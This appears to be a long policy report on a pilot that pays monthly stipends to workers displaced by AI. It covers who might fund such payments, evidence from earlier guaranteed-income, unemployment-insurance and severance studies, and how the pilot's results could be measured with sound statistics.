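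Training has attracted the broadest group of donors. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US in June 2026 to help workers move into new jobs. Its main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It had already secured more than half of its $1 billion target, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). The money will pay for apprenticeships, short courses and help finding work, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Infosys, where Dean Grey had his fixed-term contract, also supports it.

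RAISE US also plans to test wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Workers would get this money only after finding a new job, so it would not help those still looking. Maryland's part of the programme looks more promising for the AI Dividend. It includes a competitive fund for new ways of helping people change careers, and a pilot that combines a stipend with mentoring could plausibly apply if it recruited in the state.

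The organisers could also have applied to another OpenAI Foundation fund. The foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) announced $50 million for nonprofits that use or engage with AI, with applications open until 15 July. Earlier recipients include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven and has eliminated over $150 million of medical debt, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Dollar For received its grant to apply AI to that work. Grey's benefits chatbot would be closer to that kind of project than the stipends would. Neither F4GI nor What We Will has said whether it applied.

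OpenAI has helped pay for direct cash at least once. DiFeliciantonio (2024) reported in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the company had spent three years quietly supporting a study of monthly payments to low-income people in Texas and Illinois. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes et al., 2024) reports that 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. The payments came to about $39.6 million, roughly 13 times the AI Dividend's $3 million goal. Other donors also contributed, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. So an AI company will fund monthly cash for research, but this study selected people with low incomes, and nobody had to decide whether they had lost a job to AI.

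That difference may explain some of the companies' reluctance, though this is a guess about their motives. Research is useful whether or not AI destroys jobs, and training suggests that there will be new ones. Paying people because AI displaced them comes closer to accepting responsibility for the loss, and the eventual bill has no obvious limit. A finance director would surely estimate that bill before agreeing to the first $675,000. A year's stipend for each of the 87,000 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in early 2026 would cost just over $1 billion.

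### Should AI companies pay?

The most direct argument for company funding is that AI companies profit from a change that puts other people out of work. They also expected this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he talks about job losses to give governments and businesses time to respond, according to Fortune. Alex Bores, the New York politician with his own dividend proposal, went too far when he told Axios that AI's makers are "explicitly saying that their goal is to replace all human labor". But even without that goal, a company that expects its product to eliminate jobs, and sells it anyway, has a stronger obligation to help the workers who lose them than one taken by surprise.

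The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public appeal launched by the basic income advocate Scott Santens, argues instead that everyone should share in the proceeds of AI because the models learned from everyone's writing, art and publicly funded research. If that is right, an employed nurse has the same claim as a laid-off programmer. This argument supports a universal basic income, but it doesn't explain why the first $3 million should go to 250 displaced workers, so the pilot needs the argument from harm.

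That argument also applies to employers that use AI. If a bank replaces 40 call centre workers with a chatbot, it saves perhaps $1.7 million a year in wages at typical customer service pay, while the company whose model runs the chatbot may collect a small fraction of that in fees. If those who gain should pay, the bank owes more than the developer. The organisers have good practical reasons to start with developers, which are few, rich and easy to identify, but their case would be stronger if they also asked employers, as What We Will did when it asked Oracle for retraining money.

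Critics have reason to worry that a company would get too much credit for too little money. A gift of $1 million would support 83 people for a year, and the donor could use their stories in its advertising while many more displaced workers received nothing. The headline of Robertson's October 2026 Moneywise article, *The same firms that have caused mass layoffs*, accuses those firms of now calling for basic income. SiliconSnark wrote "The Money Is Real. The Timing Is Louder" in a similar complaint about the OpenAI Foundation's pledge.

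This is a good reason to set terms for a gift but not to refuse one, since the 83 people can pay their rent with it either way. The organisers could insist that donors have no access to recipients, no say over published results and no right to use the programme in advertising. As a partial safeguard, RAISE US bars corporate contributions from its policy research, though companies pay for much of its other work. Keeping corporate money separate from policy work would be harder for the AI Dividend, because one of its two partners campaigns for stricter layoff laws and a say for workers in how companies use AI. The organisers might hesitate to criticise a donor even if it made no threats.

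A donor can also lose interest. Business Insider reports that Altman, after spending $14 million of his own money on cash research, no longer thinks basic income is a good plan. Santens names Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, as another of the few technology leaders who have put serious money into basic income, but dates his gifts to between 2020 and 2023. Any company would be just as free to stop giving. The organisers can protect recipients by admitting people only when the money for their full term is in the bank. If a company pledged $1 million a year for three years, the first instalment would cover 83 people, and the organisers shouldn't promise places to anyone else until the second arrived.

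F4GI has not published a reply to these objections. The closest thing to one comes from What We Will, which describes its approach as "solidarity, not charity". It criticises charities for depending on outside funding, and argues that laid-off workers have skills, contacts and time to offer one another. That argument is convincing for interview practice, job leads and some of the mentoring, but not for the stipend, because people who have lost their incomes can't give one another $1,000 a month.

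People who still have jobs could supply some of the money. Union of the Future Unemployed, the January plan, suggests that well-paid tech workers who fear for their own jobs might contribute to mutual aid. If 2,000 of them gave $25 a month, they would raise $600,000 a year, enough to fund ongoing stipends for 50 people. The more than 1,000 signatories of the AI Pledge for Humanity are another possible source. Its founding signatories have committed to giving some of their income or wealth to basic income organisations and pilots, although signing doesn't commit anyone to a particular amount.

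Foundations are more usual donors to worker centers than AI companies are. According to the January plan, the National Domestic Workers Alliance, one of the plan's models, got 95% of its $28 million in 2024 revenue from foundation grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that several large foundations, including MacArthur, have committed $500 million to AI work independent of the companies. Foundations can lose interest too, but they don't sell the technology that the recipients blame for their unemployment. For the next $300,000, they look like a better prospect than the AI companies.

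### How a shortage would show

In May, Business Insider reported a shorter term and payments of "up to $1,000". Both could be early signs that the programme is short of money, which programmes rarely announce, though the organisers may have had other reasons. A dated list of the terms they promised each group of recipients would settle the question.

Delays to new cohorts would be harder to notice, because the pilot selects people on a rolling basis and has no published schedule. The survey could stay open for months while the organisers admitted nobody. This would harm applicants even though they had been promised nothing, since some would put off taking a course or a poor job while they waited. Stating on the website how many funded places are left would prevent most of that harm.

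The worst failure would be to accept people and then not pay them, since they may already have made commitments based on the promised payments. There is no public report of this happening. The organisers could reduce the risk by keeping two months' payments in reserve, which for 50 people is $100,000. That is a third of the initial $300,000, and setting it aside would have meant about eight fewer people in the first year.

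Outsiders should eventually be able to see what F4GI raised and spent, because US charities must publish an annual tax return, though they can withhold donors' names. If F4GI's accounts follow the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and it can extend the deadline to November. By November, the last payment would already have been due even for a recipient who joined in the autumn of 2026 for a full year.

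## What earlier cash experiments found

The organisers of the AI Dividend haven't published any results, so the best guide to its likely effects is evidence from other programmes that gave people monthly cash. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 such temporary programmes in the United States between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 both chose recipients by lottery and have reported what happened to employment. None of the largest selected people because they had just lost a job.

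### The Compton Pledge

F4GI made the payments in one of those lottery trials, the Compton Pledge. Between February 2021 and April 2023, the program gave low-income households $300 to $600 a month, depending on how many children they had. Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers*. They drew 695 households at random from 2,097 that qualified and compared them with the other 1,402, which got nothing. The people they surveyed were mostly women, and the whole group had an average age of 35 and an average household income of about $26,000 a year.

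After 18 months, households chosen for the payments had $333 a month (10%) less income from other sources than the comparison group. The average payment was $450, counting families who never collected it, so their total income was only $92 higher. Incomes rose in both groups as the pandemic eased, but they rose less among the households with the cash. Those households also spent $302 a month less, excluding cars and other big purchases, and the researchers think they were paying off debt. They felt safer from eviction, but their psychological well-being and sense of financial security did not clearly improve.

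The drop in income is puzzling because average working hours hardly differed between the groups. The share of people in work was five percentage points lower among recipients, though this could be due to chance. The clearest change was among people who had been working less than 20 hours a week, whose employment fell by 13 points. Single mothers seem to have worked about six hours a week more, perhaps because the cash paid for childcare, but the evidence for this is weaker.

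Only 51% of the households answered the main survey, and the researchers couldn't check the answers against payroll records. The response rate was similar in both groups, but the families who did best or worst may still be missing from the data.

The trial is more reassuring about F4GI's ability to deliver money, with a reported 99.9% of payments going through. Waivers protected recipients' food benefits and cash welfare. A $500,000 fund was available to compensate anyone who still lost benefits, but F4GI had not used it by May 2025. The AI Dividend may still need a similar fund because it is unlikely to have the same waivers.

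Half of the Compton households were paid twice a month and half once a quarter. The timing made little difference to most outcomes, but people paid twice a month had better food security than those paid quarterly. They also owed about $1,000 less on credit cards than the comparison group. These results modestly support the AI Dividend's choice of monthly payments.

### The OpenResearch study

The best-measured American trial took place in Texas and Illinois, with some of its funding from OpenAI and Sam Altman. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, ran the research. The trial paid $1,000 a month, the same as the AI Dividend, but for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40, with an average household income of about $29,900. At the start, 58% were employed, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates the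 study's design as high quality. In the last big survey round, 96% of participants still responded, probably because the comparison group was getting $50 a month.

In revised results from September 2025, Vivalt and colleagues found that employment was 3.9 percentage points lower among people receiving $1,000 than in the comparison group. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about the same amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year (roughly 5%) lower than the comparison group's. For each dollar of cash, a recipient's own income fell by about 16 cents and the household's by 29 cents.

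News coverage from 2024 reported a smaller fall in employment, about two points. The surveys alone still show roughly that, but state payroll records show a fall of 6.6 points, and the 3.9 figure combines the two. A move into gig work or self-employment, which payroll records leave out, could have explained the difference, but the surveys show little sign of one. The researchers think the surveys may understate the fall, because recipients seem to have come to value work more and to think less well of people who don't work. An evaluation of the AI Dividend that relies on participants' own reports could have the same problem.

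Participants mostly used the extra time for leisure. The diaries they kept in a phone app show no increase in time spent on childcare, job hunting or self-improvement. Some younger participants may have studied more, but the evidence is weak.

**Job search.** The results on job search matter most for the AI Dividend. Participants in the comparison group who were out of work stayed out for 7.8 months on average, and the cash added 0.8 months. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job, but they seem to have sent fewer applications, about 0.8 fewer every three months than the usual 5.5. They may have been choosier, but if so, it didn't get them better jobs. Their hourly pay was 11 cents lower than the comparison group's, and the data rule out a gain of more than 60 cents, or about $1,200 a year in a full-time job. The researchers also asked about benefits, schedules, discrimination and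 promotion prospects, and found no overall improvement.

In one exception reported by OPB, a woman used the cash to take a lower-paying job with prospects and ended up earning close to six figures. The AI Dividend's organisers hope for outcomes like hers, but the averages show they were rare.

**Stress and spending.** Recipients spent most of the money on ordinary things such as food, rent and transport, and gave some of it to family and friends. In the first year they reported much less stress and hunger and more satisfaction with life, but these improvements had faded by the second. The researchers aren't sure why. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, told OPB that the cash sometimes led to new costs, for example when somebody bought a car that then broke down. Recipients didn't build up noticeable savings. They finished with an estimated $1,000 or so more net debt than the comparison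 group, though they could easily have ended up with less.

The AI Dividend lasts six to 12 months, so the first-year results are the most relevant. They are better than the three-year averages, because the relief from stress was strongest in the first year and the drop in work was still small. But that year ran from late 2020 to late 2021, when much of daily life was abnormal. People who know they will receive payments for three years may also behave differently from people who will receive them for six months.

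### Does cash make people work less?

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told OPB that people do better contributing through work than getting "a check from the government". Although research at the time had found only limited effects on work, Strain worried that a permanent programme would worsen a long decline in employment among some groups. The 2025 revision strengthens that objection. If a household earns 29 cents less for each dollar it receives, a government has to spend much more to raise its income by a given amount.

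Sara Kimberlin, who directs Stanford's Center on Poverty and Inequality, reads the same study more favourably. In Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here’s How People Spend It*, she points out that employment rose in both groups as the economy recovered, though less among recipients. But comparing the two groups removes the effect of the recovery, and the gap remains. Kimberlin also suggests that parents may have worked less to look after their children. OpenResearch met a father who cut his restaurant hours to be with his four-year-old, but the time diaries show no such pattern overall, and people without children cut their earnings the most.

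A better reply is that people who give up some pay for time off must value the time more than the money. Vivalt and colleagues make this point themselves. This is a good argument that the cash made people better off, although taxpayers might still not want to pay for it.

Reviews of the American trials disagree about whether work falls. Across the 30 trials, Corinth and Mayhew find that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the four with at least 500 recipients, it fell by an average of 3.2 points. Results from individual trials range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, which is far too wide to reflect real differences between cities. Half of the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average more than a third of participants dropped out, so a few people happening to find or lose jobs could produce a large effect in either direction.

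The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes the opposite, that cash strengthens employment. It covers more than 40 pilots and reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of them. But this count gives a programme with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,000, and the memo also draws on participants' own accounts and on studies that did not assign the cash by lottery. Both organisations have a position to defend, since the Economic Security Project campaigns for cash programmes and Corinth and Mayhew work at AEI, like Strain. The AEI review is more convincing on employment because it separates the large trials from the small ones, but even the large ones have problems. The Los Angeles trial gave 3,202 people $1,000 a month for 12 months, almost exactly what the AI Dividend first promised, but lost touch with 55% of the people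 in the study.

From February 2019, Stockton, California, paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years. In the first year, the share with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, while in the comparison group it rose from 32% to 37%. Supporters often quote the 12-point rise, but a better measure of the effect is the seven-point difference between the groups, or about nine people. In their summary of the whole trial, Balakrishnan and colleagues report steadier incomes and better health but no effect on how much people worked, and most of the benefits disappeared once the pandemic began.

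There is even less evidence on the Google-funded Bay Area payments of about $1,300 a month. Marketplace describes a Ms Weeks, a mother in Santa Cruz who was attending community college. Within three months of joining, she was also supporting her mother and sister, who had moved in after her grandfather died. Her story shows how quickly a stipend meant for one person can end up supporting four, but not what would have happened without the money. Marketplace gives no measured results.

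Germany's trial is a useful contrast because its participants already had jobs. It paid 122 people aged 20 to 40 €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with 1,580 people who got nothing, according to INET Oxford's *Employment pilots point to better options for welfare reform*. The recipients didn't leave work or significantly reduce their hours, as Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) report in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, and their mental health improved. They also saved more than a third of the money, according to WU Vienna, one of the researchers' universities. By contrast, people in Texas and Illinois saved almost nothing.

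The German researchers had data on only 107 recipients, too few to show that the American result is wrong, since a 3.9-point fall in employment among them would be four people. Their result does suggest that cash does little harm to the work habits of people with steady jobs. Most of the AI Dividend's recipients, however, are looking for a job, so the outcomes that matter for them are how soon they find one and how good it is.

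### Finland's trial with unemployed people

In January 2017, Finland replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with €560 a month for two years. They didn't have to look for work, and they kept the money if they found it. Participation was compulsory, so the sample wasn't skewed toward people who were keen to join. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) used official records to compare the recipients with about 173,000 other claimants.

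The €560 was roughly what people already got after tax, so anyone who stayed out of work was no richer. But participants who found work kept more of their pay. In a job paying €2,000 a month, a participant would lose about 43% of the wage to taxes and reduced benefits, compared with about 66% for an ordinary claimant.

The basic income made little difference to how much people worked in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group's average of 49, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group's average of 77. But in January 2018 the government began cutting the benefits of claimants who did too little to find work, which affected the comparison group more, so nobody can say how much of the second-year gain came from the basic income.

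Finland's results bear on whether the AI Dividend should make its training compulsory, which is still undecided. The Finnish recipients had no obligation to attend official employment programmes, yet they spent about 97 days of the first year in them, only 11% fewer than the comparison group. That supports optional training, although people got extra money for attending, and parents had to follow the ordinary rules to claim a supplement for their children.

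The other question is whether to stop the stipend when a recipient finds a job. Letting Finns keep the money when they found work didn't draw many of them into jobs, so stopping the stipend might not keep many people from taking one. The Oregon parent would have lost $174 a month by taking her old job back, but she may still have wanted it for her career. But a third of the Finnish group had only a basic education and long-term unemployment was common, so many of them may have had no job offers, and therefore less opportunity to respond to money than an experienced engineer with two offers.

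### Severance pay and longer unemployment insurance

Research on severance pay is closer to the AI Dividend's situation, because the people studied had just lost a steady job. The economists David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber studied more than half a million job losers in Austria, where the law gave two months' pay to people who had been with their employer for at least three years. Somebody laid off after 37 months got the money, unlike an otherwise very similar person laid off after 35. For a typical American customer service worker, two months' pay would be about $7,100, or roughly seven months of the AI Dividend.

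People with severance pay found jobs at a rate 8% to 12% lower than people without it. Extending unemployment insurance (UI) from 20 to 30 weeks lowered the rate by 5% to 9%. The extra time did not lead to noticeably better jobs in either case, as the new jobs paid about the same and lasted about as long.

Other studies of UI are more encouraging. Vivalt and colleagues describe a mostly European literature in which some researchers find that generous benefits lead to better jobs and others find that they don't. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber, for example, studied an Austrian rule that gave people aged 40 and over nine more weeks of benefits. They earned about 0.5% more in their next job, which is $18 a month on a customer service wage.

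One reason for such small gains is that a longer search gives people time to find a job that suits them, but it also lets their skills go out of date and may make employers wary of them. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender estimated that each additional month without work lowers the pay people are offered by about 0.8%. An average change of zero can therefore combine gains for people who used the time well with losses for people who waited too long. Skills probably go out of date faster in software than in most occupations, which is a reason to combine the cash with up-to-date training.

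Chetty studied American claimants and concluded that about 60% of the delay in job-finding caused by unemployment insurance happens because people have enough cash to keep looking, and 40% because taking a job would end their benefits, so a slower return to work doesn't mean that people are lazy. Higher benefits greatly lengthened job searches among people without savings but barely affected people with savings. The stipend may therefore make little difference to how a laid-off Oracle engineer with a good severance package looks for work. It is more likely to change the plans of a bootcamp graduate who can't pay next month's rent.

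UI research also allows a rough forecast. Cohen and Ganong (2024) combined 52 studies and found that raising benefits by 10% makes unemployment last about 3% longer. The Oregon parent gets $2,340 a month in UI, so the stipend would raise her income by 43%. At that rate, she would be out of work about 13% longer, so a 16-week job search would take about 18 weeks.

This is probably too high if the stipend continues after she finds work. UI stops when someone takes a job, which gives people another reason to wait. The OpenResearch payments didn't stop, and Vivalt and colleagues calculate that they lengthened unemployment by much less than the UI studies would predict.

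### Artists and the work they prefer

The illustrators, copywriters and other creative workers Cort hopes to reach may respond to cash differently. Many already combine the work they care about with a job that pays the rent, so extra money can change what work they do as well as how much.

Ireland chose 2,000 artists by lottery and paid them €325 a week, or about €1,400 a month, for three years. In the second year, they spent 11 more hours a week on creative work and 3.5 fewer on other jobs than 996 artists in a comparison group, according to Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*. In total, they worked more than seven hours a week longer than the comparison group. Almost a third said they had become better able to live from art alone.

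A programme in New York State paid artists $1,000 a month for 18 months, with similar but smaller effects. Common Ground's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month* reports that recipients did 3.9 more hours of arts work a week and 2.4 fewer hours of other work than applicants who weren't selected. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work-Preference Labor Supply Model* (2025) explains this by assuming that artists value the work itself as well as the pay, so cash lets them do more of it. Ordinary economic models assume that people work for money and would rather have free time, so they predict that cash will make people work less.

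Artists reported these hours themselves, and some of the hours were unpaid. Because they received money for being artists, they may also have felt that they should report a lot of art. Still, the pattern held in two countries, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop working when they get cash.

*Basic Income for the Arts* (Ireland's Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, 2025) counts less work in other sectors as a success because it keeps people in the arts, but that effect may not be good news for the AI Dividend. An illustrator whose clients have switched to image generators may need to leave illustration, and a stipend could make it easier to put that off for a year. The same could happen to a bootcamp graduate who has always wanted to be a programmer. The retraining studies found that people from AI-exposed occupations tended to gain most by moving into less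 exposed ones. If the organisers fund creative workers, they should ask how much those workers earned from the additional hours as well as how many they worked.

### A better search or less need to work

Most of these results reflect two ways cash can affect an unemployed person. It can pay for a better job search. Someone with $1,000 a month can turn down a warehouse job in the second month and wait for a better one in the fourth. Cash also reduces the need to work, which economists call the income effect. If the rent is covered, it is easier to spend another month at home, and a dull job looks less attractive.

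Both make unemployment longer, so the time that recipients take to find a job can't show which is at work. Other outcomes can.

| What to look at | If cash pays for a better search | If cash reduces the need to work |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the next job | Longer | Longer |
| Time spent searching | The same or more | Less |
| Applications | Better chosen | Fewer |
| Offers turned down | Mostly for poor pay or fit | For many reasons, including wanting time off |
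| Pay in the next job | Higher | No higher |
| Time in the next job | Longer | No longer |

In the OpenResearch study, recipients applied for fewer jobs, didn't clearly choose them better, and didn't end up in better ones. That looks more like the income effect. But recipients were also more likely to be looking for work, by seven percentage points towards the end, which doesn't fit with people simply losing interest in work. The approaching end of the payments probably explains part of that difference.

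Before publishing, the researchers asked economists to predict the results, and 43 answered the questions on employment. The economists predicted the fall in work fairly well, but they wrongly expected recipients to search less for work and to find better-paid jobs.

A longer search also has to lead to quite a large raise to pay for itself. Suppose a call centre worker who usually earns $3,570 a month waits one more month and finds a job that pays 3% more. She gains $107 a month and needs almost three years to make up for the month's pay she missed. A new programmer who holds out for a first programming job instead of taking unrelated work could gain far more, because their whole career may depend on it. The possibility of such a gain, which none of these studies measured, is the best reason to expect the AI Dividend to do better than they did, though it assumes that programming jobs are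 available.

### What carries over to laid-off workers

| | Recipients | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton | 695 low-income households | $300 to $600 a month | 2 years | No change in hours; 5 points fewer in work, possibly chance |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 low-income adults under 41 | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 3.9 points fewer in work; 1 to 2 hours a week less |
| Stockton | 125 residents | $500 a month | 2 years | No clear effect |
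| Bay Area | Residents including a single mother | About $1,300 a month | 1 year | Not reported |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month, replacing benefits | 2 years | 1.5 days more in year one, possibly chance; 6.6 more in year two |
| Austria | Laid-off workers with three years in the job | Two months' pay | One payment | Rate of finding work 8% to 12% lower |
| Ireland | 2,000 artists | €325 a week | 3 years | 11 hours a week more art; 3.5 hours less other work |
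| New York State | Artists on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 18 months | 3.9 hours a week more art; 2.4 hours less other work |
| Germany | 122 people with jobs | €1,200 a month | 3 years | No significant change |

The biggest difference between the earlier American trials and the AI Dividend is who receives the money. Most recipients in those trials had been poor for years and hadn't just lost a career. The payments in the OpenResearch study were worth 40% of the average household's previous income, while $1,000 a month is 15% of even a poorly paid software developer's old salary. The developer still has a strong reason to get back to work, so the income effect should be weaker. A displaced professional may also have a mortgage and a sense of identity tied to the job, and $1,000 a month does little to protect either.

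In the OpenResearch data, people who started with higher household incomes cut their earnings more than poorer people did, but people with degrees cut back less than those without, and degree holders' wages may have risen. The researchers treat such comparisons as exploratory. The main ones are by income, education, age and sex. The paper doesn't separate out the 42% of participants who were out of work at the start, who would be the most useful group for predicting the AI Dividend's results.

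The job market has changed too. For most of the time the large American trials were running, employers were hiring quickly, and a person who turned down one job could expect to find another. The cash had larger effects in Texas than in Illinois, and the researchers suggest faster job growth in Texas as one possible explanation. A young programmer in 2026 can't be nearly as confident of finding another job, so may take the first offer with or without a stipend. Extra time to search also helps less when there are fewer good jobs to find.

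The AI Dividend adds training, mentoring and a daily meeting, which the American cash trials didn't offer. Its recipients have also volunteered for a programme meant to get them back to work. For both reasons, they should search harder for jobs than people who only received money, which could make the pilot look better than cash alone would.

The studies suggest that recipients will be noticeably less worried while the payments last and will take a few weeks longer to find work. The cash alone probably won't raise their pay much. If they end up in clearly better jobs, the mentoring and projects are more likely than the cash to be the reason, or the organisers may have picked people who would have done well anyway. A fall in employment as large as the one OpenResearch found would mean two fewer people working out of 50, which is too few to notice.

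## Measuring whether the pilot works

Kaitlin Cort and Nicholas Salazar told Business Insider in May that they wanted to test what a safety net for widespread AI disruption could look like. The organisers are collecting data on how the money helps recipients, according to Moneywise. Eli Berk-Rauch leads the research. As of early December 2026, there is no public evaluation plan, comparison group, list of outcomes or interim result.

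It isn't clear how long the organisers will follow people. At the launch, de Boer wrote that they would track recipients through 2027. But according to a passage of Merchant's article that a forum user, porcoesphino, copied into an online discussion, the stipend runs "through 2026 and into 2027". De Boer may have mistaken the payment period for a research period.

What We Will separately plans research led by its members, who would study working conditions, compare policy proposals and publish what they find. Laid-off workers would probably think of questions that an outside economist would miss. They are less well placed to judge whether the pilot worked, since many will know the organisers and want it to continue.

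### Why following recipients is not enough

In the January plan, Union of the Future Unemployed, Cort's team set a target of helping at least ten laid-off workers into their next job within 18 months. A programme with no effect could easily meet that target. If half of the AI Dividend's 50 recipients would have found work within a year anyway, the organisers could report 25 successes that the programme didn't cause.

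Employment rose among recipients in the OpenResearch trial, as Scientific American reported, but it would have risen slightly more without the cash. Anyone who had followed only the recipients would have wrongly credited the cash for the increase.

Rolling selection makes it harder to guess what would have happened without the pilot. Perhaps 20 of the 50 would have found jobs unaided if the assessors mostly chose people in the deepest trouble, or 32 if they mostly chose determined people whom Cort had mentored. So if 30 recipients find work, the pilot might have put ten more people into jobs or kept two from getting one, and surveying the 30 more closely wouldn't show which.

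Measures of stress and debt have the same problem. People tend to apply for help when things are at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better six months later even without a stipend.

### How big an effect could 50 people reveal?

Suppose the organisers found 50 similar people who received no stipend, and half of them found work within a year. Even if the stipend made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap of five or more between the two groups in the number who found work in over a third of such trials.

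The standard error is the usual measure of this luck. For two groups of 50 people with a 50% employment rate in each, the standard error of the difference between their rates is √(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10, or ten percentage points.

Researchers normally call a result *statistically significant* at the 5% level if luck alone would produce a gap that large in no more than one trial in 20. The gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 20 points here. *Power* is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. If the stipend raised employment by 20 points, the measured gap would fall below the threshold about half the time, so the power would be 50%. To reach the customary 80%, the true effect must be about eight points (0.84 standard errors) larger. The trial could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more, such as 39 recipients in work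 compared with 25 people in the unpaid group.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| People in each group | Smallest difference reliably detected | Stipends for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 points | $300,000 |
| 50 | 28 points | $600,000 |
| 250 | 13 points | $3 million |
| 1,570 | 5 points | $18.8 million |

A programme that got five more people in every hundred into work might well be worth having, but the organisers would need more than six times their $3 million goal to detect a gain that small reliably. With 50 recipients, they would detect it only about 8% of the time. Even then, they would overestimate it at least fourfold, because an estimated gain must be at least 20 points to be statistically significant.

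A statistically insignificant result also wouldn't prove that the stipend was useless. If 27 recipients and 25 non-recipients found work, the measured gain would be four percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 16-point loss to a 24-point gain.

Reviewers can add to the exaggeration. The University of Chicago Inclusive Economy Lab (2025) chose which cash studies to highlight partly by whether their results were statistically significant. Among small trials, that rule favours those that overestimated the effect by chance. Landry (2024) used a better rule, limiting a review of guaranteed income pilots to those that met the highest evaluation standards, regardless of their results.

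The cheapest way to improve the pilot's odds of detecting an effect is to survey more people who don't receive the income, since they cost far less than recipients. With 50 recipients, expanding the comparison group to 200 people lowers the smallest detectable difference from 28 points to 22. Adding more people to the comparison group can't lower it below about 20, because the chance variation among the 50 recipients remains.

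Differences between small groups are also easier to detect when the outcome varies by degree. Suppose scores on a stress questionnaire have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of eight points. With two groups of 50, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 4.5 points. If everyone had also filled it in before the first payment, and those earlier scores predicted the later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.7), the detectable difference would drop to 3.2 points. The organisers may have missed the chance to collect earlier scores from the first recipients, unless they asked such questions in the application survey. Even if they did, applicants had a reason to make their situation sound bad.

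### What a pilot this size can establish

The 100-person Ann Arbor pilot gives a fair idea of what to expect. The University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor* reports that recipients spent the money mainly on necessities and that it changed how they felt about their lives and work. The researchers had not yet found measurable improvements in food or housing security. They did find that some of the money went to household supplies, which SNAP benefits don't cover, and a small study is good at finding gaps like this in existing support.

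The AI Dividend's organisers could answer five practical questions without detecting any effect on employment.

| Question | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Can assessors tell who lost work to AI? | How often two people agree after assessing the same application separately | Before selection |
| Does the money arrive? | Share of payments received on the due date; days taken to fix a failure | Every month |
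| What do recipients need? | Debts, overdue rent, health cover, lost benefits and requests for help | Before the first payment, then every three months until a year after the last |
| Who drops out? | Date and reason, with separate records for training and surveys | As it happens, with a phone call within a month |
| How do recipients make choices? | Interviews about particular decisions | After the first month, before the last payment and six months after it |

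**Eligibility.** Suppose two assessors agree on 80 of 100 applications. If each accepted half the applications at random, they would agree on about 50. The assessors therefore reached 30 of the 50 further agreements possible, a score of 60% on a measure called kappa. The organisers could calculate kappa separately for laid-off staff, freelancers and new graduates, and would probably find the lowest agreement among the graduates. Low agreement would show that a place in the pilot depended heavily on who read the form. Even assessors who agree could be wrong, because they might share a mistaken belief about AI.

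**Payments.** Fifty people paid monthly for a year would receive 600 payments. At the 99.9% success rate F4GI achieved in Compton, fewer than one would fail on average. Several failures would suggest that something about this group, such as frequent moves between states, was disrupting payments.

**Dropping out.** Recipients may stop attending the morning meeting but still want the stipend, or ignore surveys but attend every day. If the organisers record both cases as "dropped out", they won't know what to fix. They should also be careful with percentages based on so few people. If ten of 50 recipients left the training, the rate in a larger programme with similar people could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

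A question such as "Did the money help you find a better job?" encourages recipients to say yes out of gratitude. An interviewer would learn more about their choices by asking about the last job they turned down, what it paid and what they would have done without the stipend. The answers couldn't prove what would have happened without it, but they could reveal reasons that the organisers hadn't considered. Interviews can also record small purchases like those that a reporter told Marketplace had "made all the difference" to Bay Area recipients.

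OpenResearch interviewed 155 people in depth once or twice a year, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. The AI Dividend is small enough to interview everybody. The interviewers shouldn't be the recipients' mentors or anyone involved in the payments, since few recipients would tell those people that they had stopped looking for work.

The interviews after the last payment matter most for judging whether the pilot left people better off, and they are the easiest to neglect once the money has gone. Some of the first recipients may already have had their last payment, so the organisers should interview them now.

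### Fairer comparisons for a second cohort

A lottery among eligible applicants would give the organisers the best comparison group. If 150 people qualify for 50 places, the draw doesn't reduce the number who get help, and the 100 who miss out should resemble the winners in motivation and need. Researchers would have to leave anyone given a reserved place because of an emergency out of the comparison, since the organisers would have chosen them for being worse off. If draws are monthly, researchers should compare winners and losers from the same month, so that a sudden improvement in the job market doesn't look like an effect of the cash.

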